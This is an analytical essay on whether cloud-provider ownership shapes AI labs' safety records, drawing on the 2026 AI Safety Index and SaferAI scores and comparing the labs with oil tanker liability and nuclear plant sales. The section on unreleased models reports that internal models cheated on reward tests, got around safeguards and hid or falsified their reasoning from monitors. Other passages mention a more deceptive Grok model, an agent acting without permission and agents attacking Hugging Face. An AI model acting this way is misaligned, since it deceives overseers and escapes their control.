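The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3 for the July 2026 edition of its index. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded labs in the areas they knew best, from A (4 points) to F (0). A lab's overall score is the average of its six area scores. The institute set no weights within an area, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most.

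Much of the evidence comes from the labs themselves. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey, and the institute had to assume that official statements were true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use and who checks its decisions. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian lab Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores cover only written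 commitments, so they don't show whether companies keep them, and a company can raise its score by rewriting its framework.

One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index clearly favours some forms of ownership. It measures whether a company's legal structure lets safety override profit, and gives public benefit corporations as a good example, so a division of an ordinary corporation can hardly score well. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI total several hundred words, while Google DeepMind's reads "For-profit company (part of Google)".

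The effect on the overall score is small, though. If experts weighted the four governance indicators equally, this one would make up a twenty-fourth of the total, and moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.17 points. That could explain more than half of OpenAI's 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind, but not much of Anthropic's 0.65-point lead.

Other indicators count against owned labs because they include the parent company's record, whereas a separate lab has no older products to be blamed for. The experts marked Meta down over children's safety, citing a $375 million jury finding that concerned its social networks more than its AI models. They also marked Google DeepMind down over lawsuits about Character.ai's chatbots, although Google never bought that company.

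SaferAI's criteria look more neutral. Large corporations already have auditors and risk officers, so owned labs should find some of the governance criteria easier to meet. But few companies of any kind had met those criteria. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to that of an executive in charge of risk.

### The labs side by side

For each lab, the table covers the model that the Future of Life Institute graded, unless the table names another. The SaferAI scores come from its mid-2025 round. Z.ai is a Beijing lab that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are the closest to independent of the labs in the index, although technology companies own shares in Z.ai and Mistral.

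| Group | Lab and model | Safety card | Named outside testers before release | First framework | Staged or restricted release | Index score | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Same day | British AI Security Institute | 2023 | Yes (Mythos Preview) | 2.66 | 35% |
| Tied | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Same day | Five organisations | 2023 | Yes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.28 | 33% |
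| Owned | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same day (Gemini 3 Pro) | Three firms | 2024 | Yes (Gemini 4) | 2.01 | 20% |
| Owned | Meta, Muse Spark | Within two months | Eight firms, some as advisers | 2025 | None reported | 1.32 | 22% |
| Owned | Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No tests of dangerous abilities | None | None | None reported | 0.87 | No framework to rate |
| Owned | xAI, Grok 4.1 | Same day | None | 2025 | None reported | 0.65 | 18% |
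| Near independent | Z.ai, GLM-5 | No tests of dangerous abilities | None | None | None reported | 0.88 | No framework to rate |
| Near independent | DeepSeek, V4 | No tests of dangerous abilities | None | None | None reported | 0.47 | No framework to rate |
| Near independent | Mistral, Large 3 | No tests of dangerous abilities | None | None | None reported | 0.33 | No framework to rate |

The delay between a model's release and its safety card used to be a useful measure. In 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI took six weeks for Grok 4. The delay is now less informative about American labs because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. A lab that publishes on time may only be obeying the law, so the card's contents matter more than its date.

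The labs differ more clearly in their outside testing, but not according to who owns them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that the longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks. Both pay some of their testers and have the final say over what their cards report about the findings. Anthropic named only one tester for Opus 4.7, and an expert on the panel criticised its "minimal external footprint". Meta named the most testers, but one was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025. None of the nine labs had independent experts review the quality of its own evaluations.

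The time between major models doesn't follow ownership in a simple way. OpenAI went about two months between GPT-5.5 and the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Google went seven months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4, and Meta about a year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. The two owned labs were slower, which is consistent with a rich parent letting a lab take its time, but neither company appears to have spent that time mainly on safety. Google had missed a deadline, and Meta was rebuilding its AI division after Llama 4 disappointed users.

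Staged releases come almost entirely from the three labs with the strongest models. A lab has little reason to restrict a model that can't do much harm. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, which rules out a staged release because nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Do the groups differ more than the labs within them?

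On the institute's index, the two tied labs average 2.47 points, the four owned labs 1.21 and the three near-independent labs 0.56. Differences between the three groups account for about 77% of the variance in scores.

That result depends heavily on how the labs are grouped. Grouped together, the five separate labs average 1.32 points against 1.21 for the owned labs, and ownership accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The separate labs have both the best and the worst scores in the index, so legal separation from a data-centre company can't by itself explain why Anthropic and OpenAI score above the others.

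Grouping the labs by model strength fits better than grouping them as owned, tied or independent. Separating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the strongest public models, from the other six labs accounts for 85% of the variation. These three also have the most money for testing and attract the most scrutiny from governments and the press. Cloud companies' money may have helped the two tied labs reach that position, so the ties could still matter indirectly. But with only nine labs, many groupings would fit well by chance.

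SaferAI's mid-2025 scores look more favourable to the tied labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI each scored at least 11 points more than Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the five labs had been ranked at random, the chance of these two taking the top two places would have been one in ten. The institute's index also ranks these two labs highest, but it is hardly separate evidence because it uses SaferAI's criteria for one of its six areas.

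### xAI before and after SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, at a valuation of about $250 billion. The purchase is the clearest recent change of ownership at a large lab. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published two months earlier, gave xAI a D and a score of 1.17. By the summer edition, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, with an F and a score of 0.65. The index's experts found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and no sign of a meaningful safety team.

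Most of what lowered xAI's score happened while the lab was still independent. The experts graded Grok 4.1, whose model card is dated November 17, 2025, eleven weeks before SpaceX bought xAI. In that card, xAI reported that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. The experts also cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Those reports emerged around the turn of the year, also before the purchase.

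DeepSeek had no change of owner, yet its score fell slightly more than xAI's, from 1.02 to 0.47. Some of both declines may come from changes to the index, which added a new expert and indicators for safety incidents and military use.

One lapse did come after the purchase, when xAI failed for the first time to answer the institute's survey, sent out in April 2026. The change of owner may have caused this, but so may SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public, because companies preparing a listing limit what they say. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that this "quiet period" let Elon Musk avoid elaborating on xAI's for-profit status in court that spring.

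The lab also took a more cautious step under SpaceX, agreeing in May to let the government test its models. Google and Microsoft did the same, so pressure from Washington probably explains the decision better than the new owner does.

Even with better timing, the purchase would be a poor test of vertical integration, because xAI already ran its own data centres and Musk controlled the lab before and after. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses put more assets at risk if a model causes a disaster, which should in theory encourage care, but Musk is still the person weighing that risk.

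xAI had already given up a legal commitment while it was independent. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment, and ended that status in May 2024. It went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for at least a year afterwards. No cloud provider owned xAI when it made this decision, so a lab can drop such a promise without pressure from one.

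After the purchase, the lab took the name SpaceXAI, and in July it released Grok 4.5, aimed at business customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* and a headline beside it. Later editions of the index should be a fairer test because they will grade models the lab built and released under SpaceX.

### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta's score, by contrast, rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the two editions without any change of ownership, moving it from sixth place to fourth. Meta released Llama 4 with only a short model card, but a year later it published a long report for Muse Spark covering chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

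According to that report, Muse Spark without safeguards met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make them. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. Meta also told the institute that outside testers had finished before most of its staff could use the model, whereas OpenAI said its outside tests ended only after a period of broad internal use. On this point Meta, an owned lab with a poor reputation, did better than OpenAI, a tied one.

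The index's experts noticed a change of attitude at Meta after it replaced its AI leaders. They still found that its board has no stated power over releases and that the company doesn't disclose some of its risk thresholds. Meta had also enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Its partial improvement suggests that new managers can change a lab's conduct even when its owner, and the chief executive who controls that owner, stay the same.

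The index doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft, the largest cloud providers, because it concentrates on companies with the most capable models. Both have safety frameworks, which are among the twelve listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Amazon promises not to release a model without suitable safeguards if it crosses a critical threshold for weapons of mass destruction, hacking or automated AI research. In July 2025, about ten weeks after putting its Nova Premier model on general sale, Amazon reported that the model was safe to release by those standards.

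In an earlier comparison of seven companies on the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Microsoft 0% for sharing information about risks and 1% for planning. On the same measures, Anthropic got 35% and 14%, Google DeepMind 13% and 26%, and xAI, then still independent, 28% and 0%. Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so it had few results of its own to share.

That excuse weakened in June 2026, when Microsoft released its own models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the release and the new contract that had left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for the models came about three months after their release.

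Neither company has much reason to rush out its own models. Both earn money when a customer chooses a partner's model through their clouds, and neither has a search business on Google's scale to protect. Their models have been less capable than those of the leading labs, so they have seldom had to test this advantage by deciding whether to hold back a dangerous product that customers want.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

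Chinese labs can be compared under the same government. Alibaba owns both the Qwen models and one of the country's largest cloud businesses. DeepSeek isn't owned by a cloud provider. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, resembles a tied lab because it has funding from Alibaba and Tencent.

Alibaba scored 0.87 on the index, compared with 0.88 for Z.ai and 0.47 for DeepSeek. All three got an F for risk assessment because none published tests for dangerous abilities. METR's list of frameworks contains no Chinese companies, so Moonshot, which the index doesn't grade, is also absent.

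Alibaba does benefit from being part of a large company. The experts noted that both the Qwen team and Alibaba's own security team work on the models' safety, and they praised Alibaba for disclosing how often its models misbehave. They also thought it responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission. These strengths put Alibaba ahead of DeepSeek but not ahead of Z.ai, which has no large parent company.

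The experts wrote that the Chinese labs' ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". National rules require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launching a service and label AI-generated content. No binding rule yet covers extreme risks, such as AI helping people develop biological weapons. Regardless of who owns them, all the graded Chinese labs do some of what the law requires and publish little about the risks it doesn't cover.

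Alibaba and DeepSeek both give away model weights, but their reasons may differ. A free model can bring Alibaba cloud customers who need somewhere to run it. DeepSeek has no comparable cloud business, so it gains more in reputation and recruiting than in hosting revenue. A cloud provider that owns a lab may therefore favour open release, which removes the lab's control over misuse. But DeepSeek releases its weights without that motive, so a lab doesn't need a cloud owner to choose open release.

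### Founders, rivals, regulators and shareholders

Leaders' beliefs could explain why Anthropic does well on the index and Mistral came last, without reference to who owns the data centres. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more careful lab, and they hold a majority of the general vote. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most serious risks.

Stated beliefs are an unreliable guide to how a lab will behave, though. Musk testified in 2026 that the way to build AGI safely was for its developers to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit. His lab had one of the worst records in the index. The experts also saw a gap between Demis Hassabis's public warnings and the political conduct of Google, which they found "largely uncooperative on policy". An owner can evidently overrule the head of its lab on policy.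 But the experts criticised OpenAI, which has no parent company, just as sharply for opposing safety laws.

Competition fits the history of labs' promises to pause better than ownership does. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to stop if their models became too dangerous. By mid-2026, all four had weakened or dropped their commitments, some by making them depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. Two of the labs are owned and two are tied. If pressure from cloud investors had been the main cause, the owned labs should have kept their promises longer.

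Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames competition and the lack of regulation (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). He campaigns for stricter laws, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation, but the timing of the safety frameworks supports him. Companies that signed an international agreement in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft, which METR (2025) still listed as a draft in March. The shared deadline got four companies with very different businesses to act within days of one another.

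The laws that followed apply to labs regardless of who owns them, but they may not cost a large lab enough to change what it does. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, and SaferAI found many phrases such as "may consider" in the frameworks it read. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

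Public listing could weaken safety incentives because shareholders want growth, or strengthen them because listed companies must disclose their risks. The index shows little effect in either direction. The four labs that belonged to listed companies when the institute stopped collecting evidence (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai) averaged 1.27 points, and the other five averaged 1.28. Anthropic has since gone public. Comparing its next few grades with its earlier ones will test the effect of listing, but only weakly, because its models, revenue and legal duties are all changing at the same time.

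Competition and regulation explain more of the labs' similarities than ownership does, and leadership explains some of their differences. Ownership may still change how much each of these factors affects a lab. For example, a parent company can replace a founder or fund a lab through a year without a competitive model. Nine labs are too few to separate these effects.

### Stronger models that stay inside

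All these comparisons start from released models, but the leading labs also have better models that they have not released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that the strongest internal models had been hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

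The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that labs have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

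Most of these sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

This makes release speed a much worse measure of caution than it seems. A lab may launch nothing for seven months because it has nothing better to launch, which looks like the reason for Google's long gap in 2026. A lab that launches a model every two months may still be holding back its most dangerous one, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been more restrained than their more frequent releases suggest.

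Delaying a model's release also doesn't remove the danger, because the lab's staff may already be using it. Suppose staff start using a model on day 10, outside testers finish on day 40 and the public gets it on day 60. Testing finished 20 days before the release, but 30 days after staff began using the model. OpenAI described this order of events in its answer to the institute's survey, but gave no dates. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither delay would show up in a comparison of release dates and system cards.

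Both companies in Mills's account are tied labs with enormous computing bills, yet they are giving up sales by withholding their best models. This is some evidence against the idea that debts to cloud providers force a lab to sell whatever it has. But the companies also use those models for their own research, which offsets some of the lost sales, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would eventually choose profit over safety.

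Holding back a model could cost an owned lab less. Alphabet could earn money from an unreleased Gemini model by using it to write code, design chips and improve its advertising. That weakens the pressure to release, but "internal" use could also reach far more people and systems than it would at a separate lab. A fair comparison would need the date when each lab's staff began using a model widely, how many used it and which tests it had passed by then.

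## Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill

Oil shipping has a much longer record than AI of how companies respond when one accident can cost billions of dollars. An oil company moving crude from Alaska to a refinery in California can use its own tankers or hire an independent shipper. If it uses its own, it controls the crew and maintenance but pays for any spill, whereas hiring a shipper transfers that control and most of the liability. Some shippers own little besides one tanker, which makes them judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages from a large spill.

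### The 1989 spill and the law that followed

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The ship belonged to a subsidiary of Exxon, so vertical integration did not prevent the accident. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, puts the private settlements at more than $300 million and the cost of restoring the environment at about $2 billion. A jury also awarded Alaskan fishermen $287 million in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out the punitive award as excessive in 2001.

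Congress responded with the *Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, which requires a ship's owner and operator to pay for cleaning up a spill and for the damage it does. They generally can't avoid liability by blaming a contractor. The Act raised the cap on their liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), or from $15 million to $120 million for a tanker of 100,000 tons. The cap doesn't apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. States could impose greater liability, and 20 of the 23 coastal states set no limit on liability for clean-up, for damage to natural resources or for both.

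The Act did not make the owner of the oil liable, apart from a later exception for single-hull tankers. Oil owners therefore seemed able to avoid liability by hiring ships instead of using their own. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO had warned Congress that single-ship companies with few assets would replace large, responsible carriers. President George H. W. Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed the Act in August 1990.

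### Why an oil company might keep the risk

Brooks argued that using a shipper with few assets can cost an oil company more than it saves. In one example, a voyage is worth 100 if it goes well. An accident makes it worth nothing and does 1,000 of damage. Great care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while little care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. The oil company could pay for all the damage, but the shipper has only 500. The table shows the two companies' combined expected profit, where q is the chance that the oil company has to pay whatever the shipper can't.

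| | Oil company uses its own ship | Oil company hires the shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Great care | 79 | 84 − 5q |
| Little care | 76 | 86 − 10q |

If q is zero, the companies earn the most when the oil company hires the shipper and the shipper takes little care. They make 86 instead of 79, the risk of an accident doubles, and victims recover only about half their losses.

Once q passes 0.4, the two companies together would gain if the shipper took great care, but the oil company can't see how much care the shipper takes. A bonus for safe voyages would have to be too large to be practical. Taking little care saves the shipper 8 and adds only about 5 to its own expected losses, a net gain of about 3. Great care makes the shipper just one percentage point more likely to earn the bonus, so offsetting that gain would take a bonus of about 300 on a voyage worth 100. The shipper therefore takes little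 care, and once q passes 0.7 the oil company does better to carry the oil itself, with great care.

If the damage doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 0.57. Heavier liability therefore favours integration if courts sometimes make the hirer pay. Brooks includes damage to reputation in the same risk, since the public may blame the company that owned the spilled oil.

### Which way the companies moved

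Brooks used shipping records from the US Army Corps of Engineers to find out what companies did. The Corps keeps individual companies' figures confidential, so it supplied a combined total for roughly the 20 largest oil companies, the "majors", and their shipping subsidiaries. Brooks compared that total with all the crude oil that ships carried between American ports from 1982 to 1996, and took tanker ownership figures from other government records.

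| Year | Crude shipped (million tons) | Share the majors carried | Majors' share of US tanker capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 199.2 | 27.9% | 31% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 28.8% | 31% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 62.2% | 30% |
| 1991 | 171.2 | 64.4% | 31% |
| 1993 | 147.5 | 67.4% | 34% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 66.7% | 42% |

The major oil companies moved towards integration, the opposite of what INTERTANKO and the president had feared. They also began to carry more of the country's gasoline and heating oil, though this change was smaller.

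Brooks checked several other explanations. The share of oil going by water hardly changed from 1989 to 1992, so oil had not shifted between ships and pipelines. In Britain, where the liability rules stayed the same, the majors' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while in the United States they rose by 114%. The best-known independent shippers kept serving American ports, and their rates soon returned to earlier levels, so the majors could have kept hiring them. Worldwide, the majors' share of tanker capacity fell from 13% in 1989 to 9% in 1997, which also suggests that something specific to America caused the change.

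The speed of the jump is harder to explain. If the majors had carried 29% of the oil until the Act became law in mid-August 1990, they would have needed to carry about 118% of it for the rest of the year to reach the annual figure. They must have begun carrying more before then, perhaps because they expected the law or because states were already changing their own laws. A change in how operators were classified in the records could also explain part of the jump.

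Tanker ownership shifted toward the oil majors later and for a different reason: independents withdrew ships faster than the majors did. The majors' capacity fell from about 3.8 million tons in 1990 to 3.4 million in 1996, while everyone else's fell from about 9.0 million to 4.7 million.

Some of the shipping that Brooks counted as integrated was also done by separate companies. American law barred BP's American business from domestic shipping because its parent was foreign, so Brooks included three shipping companies among the majors to capture BP's role. Leaving them out made little difference to the results. Alaska supplied about 65% of the oil, so the findings depend heavily on one trade. The direction of the change holds despite these problems, but the doubling in a single year is a poor measure of how strongly companies respond to liability.

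### Subsidiaries with other names

A large oil company could own tankers without putting all its wealth behind them. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon's shipping business became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. A few companies left shipping, at least in part. Ashland, for example, sold its Great Lakes tankers, and Amoco withdrew from the tanker business.

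A separate subsidiary doesn't always protect its parent company from liability. After the 1989 spill, American prosecutors brought criminal charges against Exxon itself, arguing that it controlled its shipping subsidiary. But when the protection holds, it seems to reduce spending on safety. Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. They compared the affected subsidiaries with others before and after the decision, and found that the added protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The affected subsidiaries had not increased production, so they seem to have spent less on pollution control.

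These subsidiaries had parents throughout, which fits Shavell's point that an owner's wealth encourages care only where a court can reach it.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

An earlier, widely cited study, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990), found companies moving away from integration. It examined how many small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s had given large companies a reason to spin off work that might later make employees ill. Ringleb and Wiggins conclude, in a passage Brooks quotes, that the wish to evade liability caused "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations."

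That figure comes from a statistical link between hazardous industries and the arrival of small firms, so it doesn't show how many of those firms took over work from a larger company. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), a later study of toxic pollution, supports only part of the argument. Small firms accounted for more pollution releases in states with strict liability, which suggests they may have specialised in riskier work there. But their number had "not necessarily grown" in response to the law, and strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases overall.

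The type of harm may explain why the two industries moved in different directions. A disease can appear decades after a worker breathes in a chemical. By then, the small employer may have closed, and nobody may be able to trace the larger company behind it. An oil spill is visible at once, and investigators can usually identify the ship and the owner of its cargo. In the terms of Brooks's example, q is much lower for a slow disease than for a spill.

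Brooks also cites research by the economist James Rebitzer on petrochemical plants, where large companies left the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors. The large companies were often better at both, but training and supervising these workers themselves would have made them liable as employers.

### Spills and inspections

Brooks shows who carried the oil but not who spilled it. There seems to be no published count that separates spills from the majors' ships from spills from independents' ships. All tankers and barges together spilled an average of 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988 and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. The number of spills fell less, from 823 a year to 525, and most of the fall within the 1980s came before the new law.

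Integration does not fully explain this improvement. In 1990, when the majors' share of domestic crude more than doubled, there were 706 spills, compared with 704 the year before. Excluding the Exxon Valdez spill, the volume spilled rose from about 1 million gallons to 6 million. The Act also required companies to replace single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones by 2010, and higher liability gave every shipowner with assets to lose a reason to take more care.

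Customers were also supervising independent shippers more closely. In 1992 the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation reported to the US Department of Energy that most large oil companies were controlling the quality of their shipping either by owning the ships or by running extensive inspection programmes and building closer links with independent owners. Shippers' daily operating costs, excluding insurance, rose by only 4% in 1990, so meeting the new standards was not very expensive for them. The oil companies paid for the inspections, which Brooks calls elaborate and costly.

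Inspection weakens a central assumption in Brooks's example, that the oil company can't see how careful the shipper is. A company that can see this can pay the shipper directly for taking care, and get much of the safety benefit of integration without owning the ship. But involvement in a contractor's safety practices can expose the company to liability. In 1972 a court in Washington state allowed a claim against Standard Oil over a contractor's negligence, largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals. A customer that fears such a ruling may prefer to know less about how its contractor works.

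The Oil Pollution Act reduces this problem for lenders. A bank with a claim on a ship can inspect it and write environmental conditions into the loan without becoming liable as an operator. The bank becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the ship much as a manager would. Under the Act, "the unexercised right to control" a ship is not enough to make the bank liable.

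### Funding a lab compared with hiring a ship

A cloud provider faces a choice similar to the oil company's. If Amazon builds its own models and one causes a disaster, its own assets are at risk. If it funds Anthropic, its loss as an investor is ordinarily limited to the value of its shares and notes, though it might still face claims for its own part in hosting and selling Claude.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Amazon, Google or Microsoft invested in separate labs to avoid liability. All three also sell their own models under their own names, which a company mainly concerned with liability would be less likely to do. The tanker record is more useful for predicting what they would do if courts began to hold investors responsible for a lab's accidents. Some might bring the work in-house, as the oil majors did. But buying a leading lab would be very expensive and competition regulators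 might intervene, so closer inspection of the labs seems more likely.

An oil company can inspect a tanker before loading it, whereas Amazon's researchers reportedly tested Claude Fable 5 after its launch. A cloud provider could require its own tests before agreeing to host a model, and a rule like the one for lenders would let it do so without taking on the lab's liability. But the same rule would also protect an investor that could have stopped a dangerous release and chose not to.

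Tanker law makes this easier by naming the companies that must pay and requiring them to prove that they can, through insurance or their own wealth. Shipowners resisted the proof requirement. A loophole let a ship that changed its operator keep the weaker pre-1990 standard for another three years, and applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994. No U.S. federal law yet sets comparable rules for harm from AI models, so a cloud provider can't estimate its q with much confidence.

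Investigators can also measure a spill in gallons and trace it to a ship. Harm from AI is sometimes as visible, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But if a criminal used stolen weights two years after the theft, investigators might never identify the model, and the incentives would more closely resemble those Ringleb and Wiggins described. A cloud provider would then have less reason to fear liability for a lab it had funded.

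The leading labs are also larger than single-ship companies. If the shipper in Brooks's example had enough money to pay for all the damage, the oil company would gain nothing by hiring it, because the combined profit would be 79 either way. Exxon's settlements, restoration costs and jury awards, including the punitive damages that the court later threw out, came to about $7.6 billion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 would have covered that total 17 times. For an accident of that size, keeping the lab separate would not let its investors escape much of the cost.

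After a far larger disaster, less of that money might be available to victims than it seems. Anthropic would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimum payments even if the disaster ended its sales, and victims could have to compete with those companies for Anthropic's remaining assets.

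## Nuclear plants sold by American utilities

American oil companies moved towards integration in 1990, but many states began to break up their integrated electricity companies at the end of the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to businesses that earned market prices for their power. Most of the other reactors stayed with price-regulated utilities, so economists could compare the safety of the two groups. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for tankers.

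### From utilities to merchant generators

A traditional American utility generated electricity, carried it over its own lines and sold it to homes and businesses in its area. Regulators set its prices to cover its operating costs and give it a return on its investments. If one of its reactors broke down, the utility ran more expensive coal or gas plants instead, and its customers eventually paid the difference. Regulators could refuse to let the utility pass on the cost of bad management, but they rarely did, because they found it hard to distinguish bad management from bad luck.

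From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition and pressed utilities to sell their power plants. A company that owned both plants and power lines could favour its own plants over a competitor's, so reformers wanted to separate the two. The buyers, known as merchant generators, had no guaranteed return. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, but three companies ended up with a third of American nuclear capacity. The separation was incomplete, since Entergy bought northern reactors to run as merchant plants while its southern utilities kept their own.

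Many people feared that safety would suffer. A utility could usually recover the cost of an extra inspection from its customers, but a merchant generator had to pay for it out of profit. Researchers who studied deregulated American airlines and railways and Britain's nuclear industry found no widespread safety lapses, according to edie's *new report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Air and rail safety improved in the long run. But the researchers warned that staff cuts, financial pressure and rapid change could weaken a company's attention to safety, especially during the transition.

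### Comparing sold and unsold plants

The main study of what happened next is the economist Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). It compares the change at sold plants with the change at unsold ones over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that faults fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold plants and from 0.9 to 0.6 at unsold ones. The unsold plants improved by 0.3 without a sale, so the method attributes only 0.2 of the sold plants' 0.5 improvement to the sale. Hausman also allowed for differences in the plants' technology and size.

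Hausman's safety measures included initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction, and escalated enforcement actions, which are the federal regulator's responses to more serious violations. She also counted fires and measured workers' radiation exposure. According to her own summary of the research, all four fell at the sold plants relative to the unsold ones. She called the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but found similar results when she varied the statistical method.

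American plants averaged about 0.7 automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor per year in the decade after 1999, so 48 reactors would have about 34 a year. That total would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance. A real improvement of 10%, or about three fewer shutdowns a year, would therefore take many years of data to detect.

In a 2013 seminar abstract, Hausman reported no evidence that safety had deteriorated and improvement on some measures. In the published version, she went somewhat further and concluded that safety improved after the sales. She also reported in the abstract that safety had improved substantially per unit of electricity. If a plant generates 10% more power with the same number of faults, its faults per unit of power fall by about 9%. That helps a government choosing how to generate electricity, but people who live near the plant face the same number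 of faults each year.

### Why merchant owners might prevent faults

The sold plants generated more electricity. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because shutdowns were shorter. Karney (2019), in *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation*, replicated the increase in output.

Running a reactor costs little more than leaving it idle, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour of running is profit. Picker's (2011) summary of Davis and Wolfram's work, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts that profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant. A ten-day shutdown therefore costs about $29 million. If $1 million of maintenance lowers the chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points, it saves a merchant owner $1.4 million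 on average. A regulated utility would gain much less, because its customers would pay for most of the replacement power.

Hausman thinks safety improved because many faults that endanger people also stop a reactor, so an owner who wants it to run has a reason to prevent them.

The same incentive can discourage an owner from stopping to check a suspected fault. Suppose engineers think a part may be defective, and that checking and repairing it would shut the plant for three days and cost $8.6 million. If they are right and the owner does nothing, the plant will later shut for 30 days, costing $86 million. The owner saves money by checking only if the chance of a defect is above one in ten. At 5%, the owner would keep the plant running, even though a failure could also harm people nearby.

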